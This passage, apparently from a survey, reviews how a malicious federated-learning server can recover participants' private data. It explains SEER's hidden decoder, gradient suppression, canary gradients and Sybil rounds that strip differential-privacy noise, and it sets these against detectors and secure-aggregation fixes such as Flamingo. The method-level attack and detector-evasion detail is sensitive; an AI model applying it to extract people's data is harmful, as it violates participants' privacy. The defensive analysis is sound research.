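Garov and colleagues then designed an attack, SEER, to pass both the filter check and D-SNR. The aggregator trains the altered weights instead of setting them by hand, so they contain no obvious pattern. It picks a property that usually only one image in a batch will have, such as being the brightest. It then uses images similar to the participants' to train the model it will send out, together with a disaggregator $d$ that removes the other images' gradients and a reconstructor $r$ that turns what is left into an image. It keeps $d$ and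 $r$ secret.

The training minimises

$$\lVert r(d(g_{\text{target}})) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq \text{target}} \lVert d(g_i) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the reconstructed image. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is what remains of the other images after the disaggregator processes them.

An example shows how this avoids detection by D-SNR. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the other three records each have the gradient (4, 3). All four have length 5, so the D-SNR is 5/15, or 0.33, the lowest possible value for four records. The participant sends the sum, (15, 13). The aggregator's secret rule is to multiply the first number by 3 and subtract 4 times the second, which gives 45 − 52 = −7. The target alone would give the same result, 9 − 16 = −7, because the rule turns every (4, 3) into zero. The participant cannot see this separation without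 knowing the rule.

The next table gives the share of 512-image batches from which SEER recovered a good copy of one image.

| Dataset | Brightest image | Reddest image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.0% | 98.6% |

SEER recovers only one image per batch, so in a batch of 512 the other 511 remain hidden. It worked on 82.1% of batches of 64 ImageNet photographs. In a comparison on batches of 128 small images, it succeeded 90% of the time, and neither check detected any of the successful attacks.

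The attacker does not need data from the participant's field. An attack trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, recovered an image from 98% of batches of shrunken skin-lesion photographs. Preparing an attack on small images took up to seven days on one graphics processor, but carrying it out took less than two seconds per batch.

### Batch normalisation and local training

Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on batch normalisation and on participants taking a single training step. Because batch normalisation depends on the whole batch, it lets the model respond to the brightest image in each batch. Without batch normalisation, the attacker would need one brightness threshold for all batches, and the chance that exactly one image passes it is about 37% for large batches. They also note that many newer models use other kinds of normalisation, and that batch normalisation often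 works poorly in federated learning because participants' data differ.

They derived this limit mathematically and did not run SEER on a model without batch normalisation. In the closest experiment, Garov and colleagues tested a version of SEER with a fixed threshold. For bright images in batches of 128, the success rate fell from 94.2% to 54.4%. But the network still used batch normalisation, so the result does not show how well SEER would work without it.

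Even a 37% success rate would be a serious risk. If the aggregator attacked five independent batches from the same participant, it would have about a 90% chance of recovering at least one image. The operator could also choose a model that uses batch normalisation.

The argument about training steps has more experimental support. SEER's decoder is designed for gradients computed at the exact weights the server sent, and ordinary training changes those weights. Garov and colleagues had eight participants train the altered model for several rounds of FedSGD, then tried the original decoder on new gradients.

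| Rounds of training since the alteration | Batches successfully attacked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 89.2% |
| 4 | 25.8% |
| 5 | 6.1% |

Wang and Li cite the drop after five rounds and argue that FedAvg, with its many local steps, would weaken the attack much more. This is plausible, but neither paper tests SEER on a FedAvg update. A FedAvg update combines all the local steps, including early ones taken while the altered weights are almost intact. The aggregator can also resend the same altered weights in the next round, and if it controls the training settings, it can ask for a single local step.

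### The warm-up test

Wang and Li also propose a detector that participants run before local training. The participant takes five training steps on 128 of its own records and watches the layers that known attacks target: the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer, and the first and last attention layers. For each layer, it records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases. To detect SEER, it also tracks the outputs of up to three batch normalisation layers.

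After each step, the detector compares every new value $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the earlier values:

$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the earlier values have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01, a new value of 0.53 has a Z-score of 3. If $\sigma$ is 0.00001, the Z-score is 3,000. Five steps provide very few earlier values, so $\sigma$ can be tiny. This may explain why Wang and Li give 4,000 as the upper bound for an ordinary ResNet-18, even though a Z-score above 3 would usually count as unusual.

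Under Wen's attack, the biases of the fully connected layers scored about 97.5 billion after one step, so the detector easily identified the altered model. The test took less than a second on a desktop graphics card.

Wang and Li report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They show results for one attack and for one honest model, which they trained centrally rather than in a federation. D-SNR also detects that attack, with an infinite score. Wang and Li show no result for SEER, so their claim that their detector covers the full range of known attacks goes well beyond their evidence.

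### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured both rates for a different detector. The detector first looks for suspicious weights, such as nearly identical neurons or evenly spaced biases. It then compares the new model with the participant's own model from the last round the participant joined. A sudden rise in errors on the participant's data, or a sudden drop in gradient size, suggests an attack.

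This comparison detects SEER because the altered model performs badly on the participant's data and produces unusually small gradients. Garov and colleagues had expected that tracking an individual participant's errors would not work, since they vary a lot between rounds.

Carletti and colleagues tested SEER and three other attacks that leave the architecture unchanged. Geminio targets images that match a written description, such as "human faces". Scale-MIA sorts records in an existing layer, and the paired-weight attack makes neurons activate in opposite pairs. The detector caught every attack in every setting. The table gives its false-alarm rates (the share of normal rounds it flagged).

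| Attack tested | 10 participants | 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| SEER | 0–7.3% | 0.1–0.9% |
| Geminio | 0% | 0% |
| Scale-MIA | 0–33.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Paired weights | 0–0.1% | 0–0.2% |

The ranges cover different datasets, all split unevenly between participants. With an even split, one Geminio test had a false-alarm rate of 22.8%. At the highest rate, 33.9%, a participant would wrongly refuse to train in about 68 of 200 normal rounds. Less sensitive settings reduced that rate to 4.1%, or about eight rounds, and still caught nearly every attack.

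The detector suits hospitals better than phones, which may have no earlier model for comparison. For that case, Carletti and colleagues suggest using a randomly initialised or public model. In simulations that included this substitute, with 30% of participants joining each round, the detector still separated attacks from normal rounds almost perfectly. But those participants returned far more often than most phones would. The gradient comparison also took 11 to 19 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor and would take much longer on a phone.

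### Attackers who adapt

Carletti and colleagues ran each attack with its creators' code and settings, so the perfect detection rate applies to attackers who do not try to avoid this detector. SEER, which its creators designed with D-SNR in mind, shows how much trying to avoid a detector can matter. An attacker could similarly train an altered model to keep its errors and gradients close to those of the previous model. This might make the attack less effective, but neither Carletti and colleagues nor Wang and Li tested it.

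Wang and Li also overlooked an attack published four months before their paper. In *The Gradient Puppeteer*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGV, which trains a model to leak every record in a batch about equally and so keeps the D-SNR low. EGGV recovered all the images in batches of eight, while SEER recovered one per batch. EGGV's D-SNR was close to that of ordinary untrained models and well below SEER's.

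Xiang and colleagues report a high D-SNR for SEER, which conflicts with Garov and colleagues' finding that it looks normal, though the two teams used different datasets. Xiang and colleagues also found that the weights that leaked the most data often had low accuracy. Participants might therefore be able to detect EGGV by comparing the new model's errors with the previous model's, but Carletti and colleagues did not include EGGV in their tests.

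Newer attacks have appeared since both detectors were published. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks an existing fully connected layer, then reconstructs the original image from that layer's inputs. It adds no layers, so strict loading does not stop it, and it does not need filters that pass the image through unchanged. But it uses the layer's biases as thresholds to separate records, which might trigger Carletti's check for suspicious weights. The same check might catch the attack in *No More Guessing*, which gives many neurons identical weights.

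Other leaks don't require the operator to alter the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's peeling attack can work on an unaltered model, and if an operator announces a leaky architecture in advance, participants' software will load it without an error.

### Who runs the checks

Wang and Li and Carletti and colleagues evaluated their detectors only in experiments, and neither team names a deployed system that runs such checks.

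A check also helps only if the attacker cannot remove it. When the aggregator's operator writes the participants' software, a malicious operator can leave the check out or make it ignore certain models. Google's phones receive the computation itself from the aggregator, so strict loading offers little protection if the aggregator can change both the model's definition and its weights. Hospitals are in a better position because they can install their own checks.

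Checks built into the participants' software are more useful against a compromised aggregator, because an intruder who can change the weights but not the software still has to pass them. Gong and colleagues note that temporary access to the server is enough for their attack, and SEER needs only one round, so the checks have to run in every round.

Under Carletti and colleagues' procedure, a participant that finds suspicious weights stops training and notifies the server. Stopping protects the participant's data in that round, but if the server is the attacker, the warning goes to the attacker and the other participants may never hear of it.

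## Secure aggregation and how a malicious aggregator gets around it

An aggregator needs only the sum of the updates to improve the model, but in ordinary federated learning it receives each update separately. Secure aggregation lets it compute the sum without receiving the individual updates in readable form. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the most influential versions, which was designed for phones.

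Pasquini and colleagues distinguish two ways the sum protects participants. It blends many updates, so each record is harder to recover. It also hides who contributed what, so an aggregator that recovers a record cannot tell whose it is. Their attack removes both protections without breaking the cryptography.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose participants A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 2. A real update can contain millions of numbers, and the protocol treats each one the same way. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B agree on 10, A and C on 4, and B and C on 7. One member of each pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

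| Participant | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +10 + 4 | 19 |
| B | 8 | −10 + 7 | 5 |
| C | 2 | −4 − 7 | −9 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The aggregator receives 19, 5 and −9. Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the messages add up to 15, the sum of the values. In general, participant $u$ with value $x_u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

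where $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that $u$ and $v$ share. The last term means that numbers wrap around at a fixed limit $R$, as hours do on a clock. If $R$ is 100, C sends 91 instead of −9, and the total of 115 wraps around to 15. Participants can then draw their masks evenly from all the numbers below $R$, which makes every possible message equally likely whatever the value behind it.

Exchanging masks as long as the updates would take a lot of communication, so each pair of participants agrees on a short seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into a long list of random-looking numbers. They agree on the seed through Diffie-Hellman key agreement, in which each participant publishes a public key and combines their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret seed. The aggregator passes the public keys along but cannot compute the seed from them. With 1,024 participants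 and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, the whole protocol takes 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unprotected.

### When participants drop out

Phones often lose their connection. If C disappears after agreeing on its masks but before sending its message, A's and B's messages add up to 24. That is their true sum, 13, plus the masks 4 and 7, which C's message would have cancelled.

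Participants prepare for dropouts with secret sharing. At the start, each one splits its private key into pieces and gives one to every other participant. Any $t$ pieces can rebuild the key, but fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. When C drops out, the others send their pieces of C's key to the aggregator, which rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 4 and 7, and subtracts them to get 13.

But C may only have been slow. If its message, −9, arrives after the aggregator has rebuilt C's key, the aggregator can add back 4 and 7 and read C's value, 2. A malicious aggregator could do this on purpose by claiming that C had dropped out.

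Each participant therefore adds another mask that only it knows, and splits the seed for this mask among the others. If C's own mask is 6, its message becomes −3, and adding back 4 and 7 gives 8 instead of 2. The other participants help remove C's own mask if C stayed, or its paired masks if C dropped out, but never both.

A malicious aggregator could still try to get both by telling some participants that C stayed and others that C dropped out. To prevent this, the version of the protocol for malicious aggregators adds a round in which each participant signs the list of survivors it received. A participant continues only when it has seen at least $t$ valid signatures on the same list.

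### Keeping out fake participants

The aggregator relays all messages between participants, including their public keys. It could invent a fake B and a fake C and agree on masks with A in their names. It would then know that A's masks were 10 and 4, and could subtract them from 19 to get 5.

The 2017 protocol prevents this with a public key infrastructure, a trusted registry that links each participant to a key for checking its signatures. Participants can register keys only for themselves, and they reject messages without a valid signature.

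Clients must then trust whoever runs the registry. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) argues that a malicious server's operator could bribe, compromise or impersonate this third party. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the sender is working for the aggregator, only who sent the message. The registry gives little protection if the aggregator's operator controls it, as could happen in FLARE's centralised setup.

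### What the security proof covers

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that if an honest-but-curious aggregator pools everything it sees with fewer than $t$ participants, the group learns nothing about the other participants' values except the sum of the values from those who stayed. If fewer than $t$ participants send their messages, the group doesn't learn the sum either.

The proof describes a simulator, a program given only the sum and the colluding participants' values. It produces a fake record of the protocol's messages that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a real one. The real messages therefore contain no usable information beyond the simulator's inputs. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, for example that Diffie-Hellman secrets look random to anyone without the private keys.

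The version for malicious aggregators needs the registry, the extra round of signatures and somewhat stronger assumptions. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it tolerates an aggregator that controls just under a third of the participants.

The sum can still reveal a participant's value even when the theorem holds. If A and B both collude with the aggregator and the threshold $t$ is three, they can subtract 5 and 8 from 15 to get C's value. The theorem also covers only privacy, not correctness, so an aggregator can still publish a false result.

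The proof also assumes that nobody else controls an honest participant's input. It treats 5, 8 and 2 as fixed numbers that the participants bring. In federated learning, each participant computes its input from weights that the aggregator sent, so the aggregator can influence the numbers before anyone masks them. Pasquini and colleagues stress that their attack would work even if a perfectly trustworthy third party did the addition.

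### Forcing every other update to zero

Pasquini and colleagues describe an attack based on model inconsistency. The server sends the target the honest model, but sends everyone else in the same round weights that produce a gradient of zero on any data. They call this gradient suppression.

ReLU makes it easy for a malicious aggregator to suppress gradients, because a neuron gets no gradient from records that don't activate it. If the aggregator sets a neuron's weights to zero and its bias to zero or below, no record can activate it. In a simple ReLU network, the aggregator can do this to the first layer and keep all later biases at or below zero, which stops the gradient in the later layers too. If the network normalises values before each ReLU, the aggregator can set the scale and shift of those normalisation layers to zero instead.

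The attack also works with other activation functions. The aggregator sets the last layer's weights to zero and makes the layer before it output zero, so the model gives the same answer for every input. In either case, only the last layer's biases can still receive a gradient. The aggregator can leave these biases out of the model or ignore their gradients.

With A and B as the suppressed participants, the earlier example becomes:

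| Participant | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +10 + 4 | 14 |
| B | 0 | −10 + 7 | −3 |
| C | 2 | −4 − 7 | −9 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The masks stay secret and every message is valid, but the sum is C's value. More participants would not protect C, because they would also contribute zeros. The aggregator also knows whose update it has, because it chose the target.

The aggregator can then apply gradient inversion to C's update, or recover more by sending C a crafted model from the start. The attack takes one round per target, and the aggregator can run honest rounds in between.

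Encrypting the updates does not stop the attack either. In some schemes, the aggregator adds up encrypted updates that it cannot read. It can still isolate one participant's update by multiplying all the others by zero, although it needs one colluding participant to see the decrypted result.

In FedAvg, a suppressed participant's gradient is zero at every local step, so it returns the altered weights $\tilde w$ unchanged. With $n$ participants, the sum is

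$$(n-1)\,\tilde w + w_{\text{target}}$$

The aggregator knows $\tilde w$ and can subtract it from the sum. Suppose it sends A and B $\tilde w = -1$ and sends C the honest weight, 0.5. A and B return −1, C returns 0.6 after training, and the sum is −1.4. Subtracting the −2 from A and B leaves 0.6, so C's training changed the weight by 0.1.

The suppressed participants can easily notice that their whole gradient is zero, which almost never happens in normal training. The target sees no such sign of the attack because its model is genuine. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that participants leave the protocol when they get a zero gradient. Too few would then remain to remove the masks, so the target's update would stay hidden.

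An aggregator can avoid such a check if it accepts a noisier result. It sends most participants a well-trained model, which produces small gradients, and sends the target an untrained model, so the target's gradient dominates the sum.

### Testing for one record with two parameters

Pasquini and colleagues also designed a subtler attack, the canary-gradient attack, which reveals a single fact about the target's data, such as whether it includes a particular photograph. The aggregator picks a few of the model's parameters and alters the target's copy of the model so that they receive a non-zero gradient only if the photograph is in the batch. In everyone else's copy, it ensures that the gradient for these parameters is always zero. The rest of each model trains normally. If the sum contains a non-zero gradient for the chosen parameters, it must have come from the target, so the aggregator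 learns that the photograph was in the target's batch.

The researchers tested this on a ResNet-20, using the scale and shift of one channel in the last normalisation layer, about 0.0007% of the model's parameters. They trained the target's model so that this channel became positive only for the chosen photograph, and set the channel's scale and shift to zero in everyone else's model. Training the target's model requires other images of the same general kind as counterexamples, but these can come from a different dataset than the participants' images.

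They tested six combinations of three image datasets, with 50 target photographs for each test. The attack never missed a photograph that was in the batch. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst case. Larger batches caused more errors because they were more likely to include an image similar to the target.

In practice, the attack would often be less conclusive than these figures suggest. The researchers tested each batch once with the photograph and once without it. Since the attack never missed the photograph, 99% accuracy means it wrongly reported the photograph in about 2% of the batches without it. If a participant used the photograph in only one in every hundred batches, about two thirds of the positive results would be false. The aggregator could still learn from a false positive that the target has a similar image.

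Local training in FedAvg could overwrite the crafted weights, but the aggregator can usually limit this by choosing a low learning rate. At a rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 64, worst-case accuracy stayed around 97%.

A check for zero gradients would not catch this attack, because many individual parameters have zero gradients even in normal training, especially late in training. To detect it, participants would have to find out whether they all received the same model.

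### Tying the masks to the model

One way for participants to check that the aggregator sent them all the same model is for each to sign a hash of the model it received and send it to the others. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the model changes. The aggregator passes on these messages but cannot forge the signatures, and participants stop if the hashes differ. The comparison can require an extra round of communication, which is a problem for phones that may disconnect.

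Pasquini and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the extra round by making the masks depend on the model. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Flamingo*, describe a simple version for their own secure aggregation protocol. In Flamingo, participants $i$ and $j$ derive a new shared seed, $h_{ij,t}$, for each round $t$. Each of them joins the seed to a hash of the model $M$ that it received, then expands the result into the mask:

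$$\mathrm{PRG}\big(h_{ij,t} \,\Vert\, \mathrm{Hash}(M)\big)$$

If both clients received the same model, they get the same mask, and it cancels as usual. If they received different models, they get unrelated masks. Suppose the aggregator suppresses A and B again, and their altered model changes the masks to 25 for A and B, 31 for A and C, and 12 for B and C. C has the honest model, so it still uses 4 and 7.

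| Participant | Model received | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Altered | 0 | +25 + 31 | 56 |
| B | Altered | 0 | −25 + 12 | −13 |
| C | Honest | 2 | −4 − 7 | −9 |
| Sum | | 2 | 32 | 34 |

The aggregator gets 34 and cannot remove the extra 32 without the seeds. It could try to obtain them by claiming that A and B had dropped out. But in Flamingo, removing masks requires help from a small, randomly chosen group of participants called decryptors, and honest ones refuse if too few participants are still online.

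This fix blocks both gradient suppression and the canary attack, since both depend on sending participants different models. Participants don't learn that an attack took place, but the aggregator gets only a meaningless sum from the round.

### Sending one harmful model to everyone

If the aggregator sends the same altered model to everyone, all the hashes match, the masks cancel and the aggregator gets the correct sum. The repair doesn't stop this attack, because it checks only whether participants received the same model, not whether the model is safe.

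Fowl's sorting layer can work on a securely aggregated gradient, because the arithmetic is the same whether the images belong to one participant or a thousand. The aggregator would not know who supplied a recovered photograph, but that is weak protection if the photograph itself identifies someone, as a legible licence plate could. The aggregator could also send a canary to everyone, which would reveal whether somebody has the chosen record, but not who.

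*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi et al., 2025) addresses one cause of these leaks. Secure aggregation hides whole updates, but it does not always hide the individual numbers in them. Suppose a crafted model leads participants A, B and C to compute the updates (5, 0, 1), (0, 8, 1) and (0, 0, 2). The first two numbers in the sum, (5, 8, 4), each come from a single participant.

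Their protocol, which extends Flamingo, reveals a number in the sum only if at least $t$ participants contributed a non-zero value to it. If $t$ is two, the aggregator learns only the 4. Participants put extra masks on their non-zero entries, and the decryptors supply the masks only for positions with enough contributors. The aggregator counts the contributors and could lie about the counts, but the decryptors would then return masks that don't match those in the sum, so the entry would stay hidden.

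To make this practical, Suimon and colleagues protect only selected fully connected layers, which hold 5% to 40% of an update's entries. The threshold would probably not stop SEER, the attack with a secret decoder, because SEER separates the target from a sum in which many records contribute to the same entries.

The protocol also lets the aggregator see which entries are non-zero in each participant's update. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor risk and exclude attacks that infer properties of the data. But a canary attack only requires knowing whether certain entries are zero. If the aggregator placed the canary in a protected layer, it could read the answer from the target's list of non-zero entries, without using the sum or sending different models.

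A malicious server does not always need a harmful model, because ordinary sums also reveal some information. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a malicious server's attacks on question-answering language models. In one test, the server saw only summed gradients but could still extract information about the overall distribution of the participants' data.

### Combining the sums of several rounds

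An aggregator can also compare the sums from different rounds. Suppose A, B and C always send 5, 8 and 2, but only two of them take part in each round.

| Round | Participants | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 13 |
| 2 | A and C | 7 |
| 3 | B and C | 10 |

Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 10, which is twice A's value. The aggregator can then calculate the other two values.

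Lam and colleagues developed an attack of this type in 2021. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it requires the aggregator to send the same weights in every round and to have extra information about who took part, and it requires participants to train on the same data each time. Random batches make the attack less effective, and it does not work on phones that take part only once. A group of hospitals that train on fixed datasets comes much closer to meeting these conditions. Checking that everyone received the same model within a round would not help, because the aggregator in this attack does send everyone the same model. Participants would have to notice that the model had not changed since the previous round.

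Reusing secrets across rounds creates another weakness. The 2017 protocol computes only one sum per setup, and so does the more efficient successor that Bell and colleagues presented in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020). Participants in the newer protocol share masks with only a few neighbours, but they still have to repeat the setup every round. An engineer might be tempted to skip the repeated setup and reuse the old secrets.

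Ma and colleagues show why reusing masks across rounds is unsafe. If C drops out of the first round, the aggregator recovers C's paired masks, 4 and 7. If C uses the same masks in the second round and stays to the end, the aggregator recovers C's own mask. It then has all three masks and can read C's second update, even though it followed the protocol in both rounds.

Flamingo avoids this by deriving new seeds for each round from long-term secrets that the aggregator never learns. This also saves time. In simulations, Flamingo trained a network on handwritten characters in about 40 minutes, while Bell's protocol took about three and a half hours.

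The new design needed its own defence against a malicious aggregator. The aggregator could ask the decryptors for C's paired masks in one round, then ask in a later round for C's individual mask from the earlier round. Flamingo prevents this by attaching the round number to each encrypted seed and making the decryptors agree on which round it is.

Ma and colleagues also found that Bell's protocol can let a malicious aggregator learn more than one sum per round. If a fifth of 5,000 participants drop out and another fifth collude, the aggregator can split the participants into two groups and learn the sum of each. This does not expose any single update, but it protects each one less because each sum combines fewer updates.

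Flamingo's guarantee requires a trusted registry of keys and a trusted source of initial randomness. It also fails if too many decryptors are malicious or offline.

### Which systems check for model inconsistency

Some recent protocols include a check, though they differ in who makes the comparison. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), the aggregator sends the model with an authentication code, which is a short tag computed from the model and a secret key. The codes pass through intermediate servers, and a participant stops training if it receives codes that don't match.

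*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers, which each hash the updated model and abort if the hashes differ. This catches a server that corrupts the sum, but only the servers compare hashes, so a participant would still need a way to confirm that it received the model the servers agreed on.

Other designs rule out the attack by assumption. In *FLiPD* (2026), Chandran, Önen and Schneider split each update between two servers that they assume will follow the protocol and never collude. They call this a practical and widely adopted trade-off because reputable organisations often run the servers, but intruders could still compromise those servers.

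Software for building federated learning systems has made the same assumption. In *Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning in Flower*, Li, Beutel and colleagues (2022) added the 2017 protocol and its successor to the Flower framework, using the versions that assume all parties follow the rules. Their software lets users set a minimum number of participants, which prevents a sum from containing only one participant's update, but gradient suppression works with any number of participants.

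It also expanded the seeds for paired masks with Python's standard random function. Python's documentation warns against using that function for security, because an attacker who sees enough of its output can predict the rest. The 2017 proof requires a secure generator, so it does not cover that implementation.

The checks described here come from research protocols, not from reports of systems in use. In their 2025 survey, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues still list model inconsistency as a threat and recommend that participants verify they all have the same model.

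Some systems cannot tie masks to the model because they give participants different models on purpose. In personalised federated learning, each participant's model suits its own data. In asynchronous federated learning, participants start and finish at different times, so the aggregator combines updates computed from different versions of the model. In both cases, masks tied to the model would fail to cancel even if the aggregator were honest. Pasquini and colleagues left this as an open problem. The per-element protocol of Suimon and colleagues avoids the problem because it does not compare models.

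## Differential privacy when the aggregator is not trusted

Secure aggregation gives the aggregator an exact sum, which can still expose a record if the aggregator has altered the model or filled the round with fake participants. Differential privacy adds random noise to the result so that it looks much the same whether or not any one record was in the data, but the protection depends on who adds the noise.

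### What the guarantee promises

Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as a round of noisy training, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much one record can change the odds of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

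Suppose an attacker knows every record but one and thinks the last record is equally likely to be in the data or not. If $\delta$ is zero, the output can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 52.5% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.995% when it is 10. Real attacks often fall short of these limits, but an $\varepsilon$ of 10 guarantees very little by itself. *Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) reports that values from 1 to 10 are common in practice.

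Before adding noise, training has to limit how far one record or participant can move the result. Clipping does this by shortening any gradient $g$ that is longer than a chosen limit $c$:

$$\bar g = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

In the earlier example, participant A's gradient was (4, −2), with a length of about 4.47. With a limit of $c = 1$, clipping shrinks it to (0.89, −0.45). Each number then gets random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma c$, where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the protection.

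Every round uses up some of the privacy budget. Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026) calculate in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* that 1,000 rounds with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 each give a total $\varepsilon$ of 100 by simple addition, or about 24 by a tighter method that accepts a slightly larger $\delta$.

The protection also depends on what counts as a record. A guarantee for single sentences or images does not hide a person who contributes thousands of them. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 22 designs that combine cryptography with differential privacy and found that only 27% protect everything a user contributes.

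### Who adds the noise

Suppose a round has 100 participants, and the privacy guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 10 in the sum of their updates.

In central differential privacy, the aggregator collects and sums the updates, then adds noise once. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that the guarantee covers the models the aggregator releases but provides no privacy from the aggregator itself. Google's guarantees for Gboard are of this kind when they depend on the server to add noise honestly.

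In local differential privacy, each participant adds all the noise needed for its privacy guarantee to its own update before sending it. No later calculation can weaken that guarantee, so the participant is protected even if the aggregator and everyone else are malicious. But the noise accumulates when the updates are summed. If 100 participants each add independent noise with standard deviation 10, the variances add, so the total noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{100} \times 10 = 100$.

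Distributed differential privacy aims to match the accuracy of central differential privacy without a trusted aggregator. With 100 participants, for example, each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum, where the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 1 = 10$.

| Arrangement | Noise each participant adds | Noise in the sum | What the aggregator must do |
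|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 10 | Keep the raw updates private and add the noise |
| Local | 10 | 100 | Nothing, if participants control their own software |
| Distributed | 1 | 10 | Let enough real participants into each round |

Capano and colleagues report that Google has used masked, noisy updates for Gboard's next-word prediction, and that Apple combines differential privacy with secure aggregation to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph. Wei and colleagues' system is labelled "distributed", but it lacks the accuracy advantage described here because each participant adds full local noise before splitting its update among intermediate servers.

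### What the noise costs in accuracy

For a simple count over $n$ people, the error grows with $\sqrt{n}$ under local differential privacy but stays constant under central differential privacy. Capano and colleagues cite a local system that Google used to collect usage statistics. It failed to detect a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports.

Lei and colleagues measured the difference in two farming projects. In one, a model outlines leaves in photographs from three sites in New York, as a step towards estimating soil nitrogen. In the other, a model predicts the next day's water loss from soil and plants at ten weather stations in California. The leaf model's score is the overlap between predicted and true outlines, and the water-loss model's score is the share of variation it explains. A perfect model would score 1 on either.

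| Training method | Leaf outlines | Water loss |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no added noise | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Federated, central noise | 0.71 ($\varepsilon$ = 10) | 0.84 ($\varepsilon$ = 10.49) |
| Federated, local noise | 0.55 ($\varepsilon$ = 100) | 0.83 ($\varepsilon$ ≈ 63) |
| Best site training alone | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Worst site training alone | 0.58 | 0.77 |

With local noise, the leaf model did worse than the worst site did alone, even with a privacy budget so large that it guarantees almost no privacy. Central noise worked better, but the best site in each project would still have done slightly better alone. The researchers emphasise the real gains over the worst site, but a farm with good data would have little reason to join.

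The budgets are not directly comparable, because only the local guarantee holds against the aggregator. Lei and colleagues protect the central version by running the aggregator in a trusted execution environment. In both projects, the budget covers one photograph or one day's measurements, not a whole farm.

These federations were also very small. Noise of a given size distorts the average less when more participants contribute, so a phone keyboard model trained with thousands of participants per round can tolerate far more noise.

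### One real participant among 99 fakes

Distributed noise protects a participant only if the others add their shares. Suppose the aggregator picks one target and fills the other 99 places with Sybil participants, which send zeros and add no noise. Secure aggregation still works as designed, but the sum it reveals is the target's update with noise of standard deviation 1 instead of 10.

Suppose a certain record in the target's data would change one number in the target's update from 0 to 5. If the aggregator guesses whether the record is there, starting from even odds, it will be right about 60% of the time with noise of 10 and about 99% of the time with noise of 1.

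Larger rounds make this worse. With 10,000 participants, each would add noise of only 0.1, and that would be the only protection for a target surrounded by fakes. Forcing the fakes to add their shares of the noise would not help, because they could tell the aggregator how much they added and it could subtract those amounts.

The obvious remedy is for everyone to add more noise. If at least $H$ of the 100 participants are honest, each can add $10/\sqrt{H}$, so that the honest participants' noise is enough on its own. If at least 50 are honest, each adds 1.41, and the total rises only to 14.1 when all 100 do so. If only one is sure to be honest, each must add 10, and the total rises to 100, the same as under local differential privacy.

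*DP-Hype* (2025), a method for choosing training settings privately, relies on this remedy, with the expectation that the effect of individual malicious participants will become negligible as the federation grows. That expectation is reasonable when a few participants misbehave independently, but not when the aggregator chooses who takes part. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, tested the effect on accuracy with 16 parties training on handwritten digits. Accuracy fell as they assumed fewer honest parties, and when they assumed only one, the model was unusable at every finite privacy budget.

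### Reconstructing data despite the noise

Boenisch and colleagues combined this weakness with trap weights, which are crafted to make some neurons respond to only one record. In one malicious round, the aggregator selects a target and its own Sybils, sends them the altered model, and receives the target's clipped gradient with a small share of the noise. It then divides the weight gradients by the bias gradients as usual.

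The researchers used Sybils because gradient suppression, the attack that makes every update except the target's zero, doesn't remove the noise. Honest participants whose gradients are zero still add their shares of the noise, so the target keeps the full protection.

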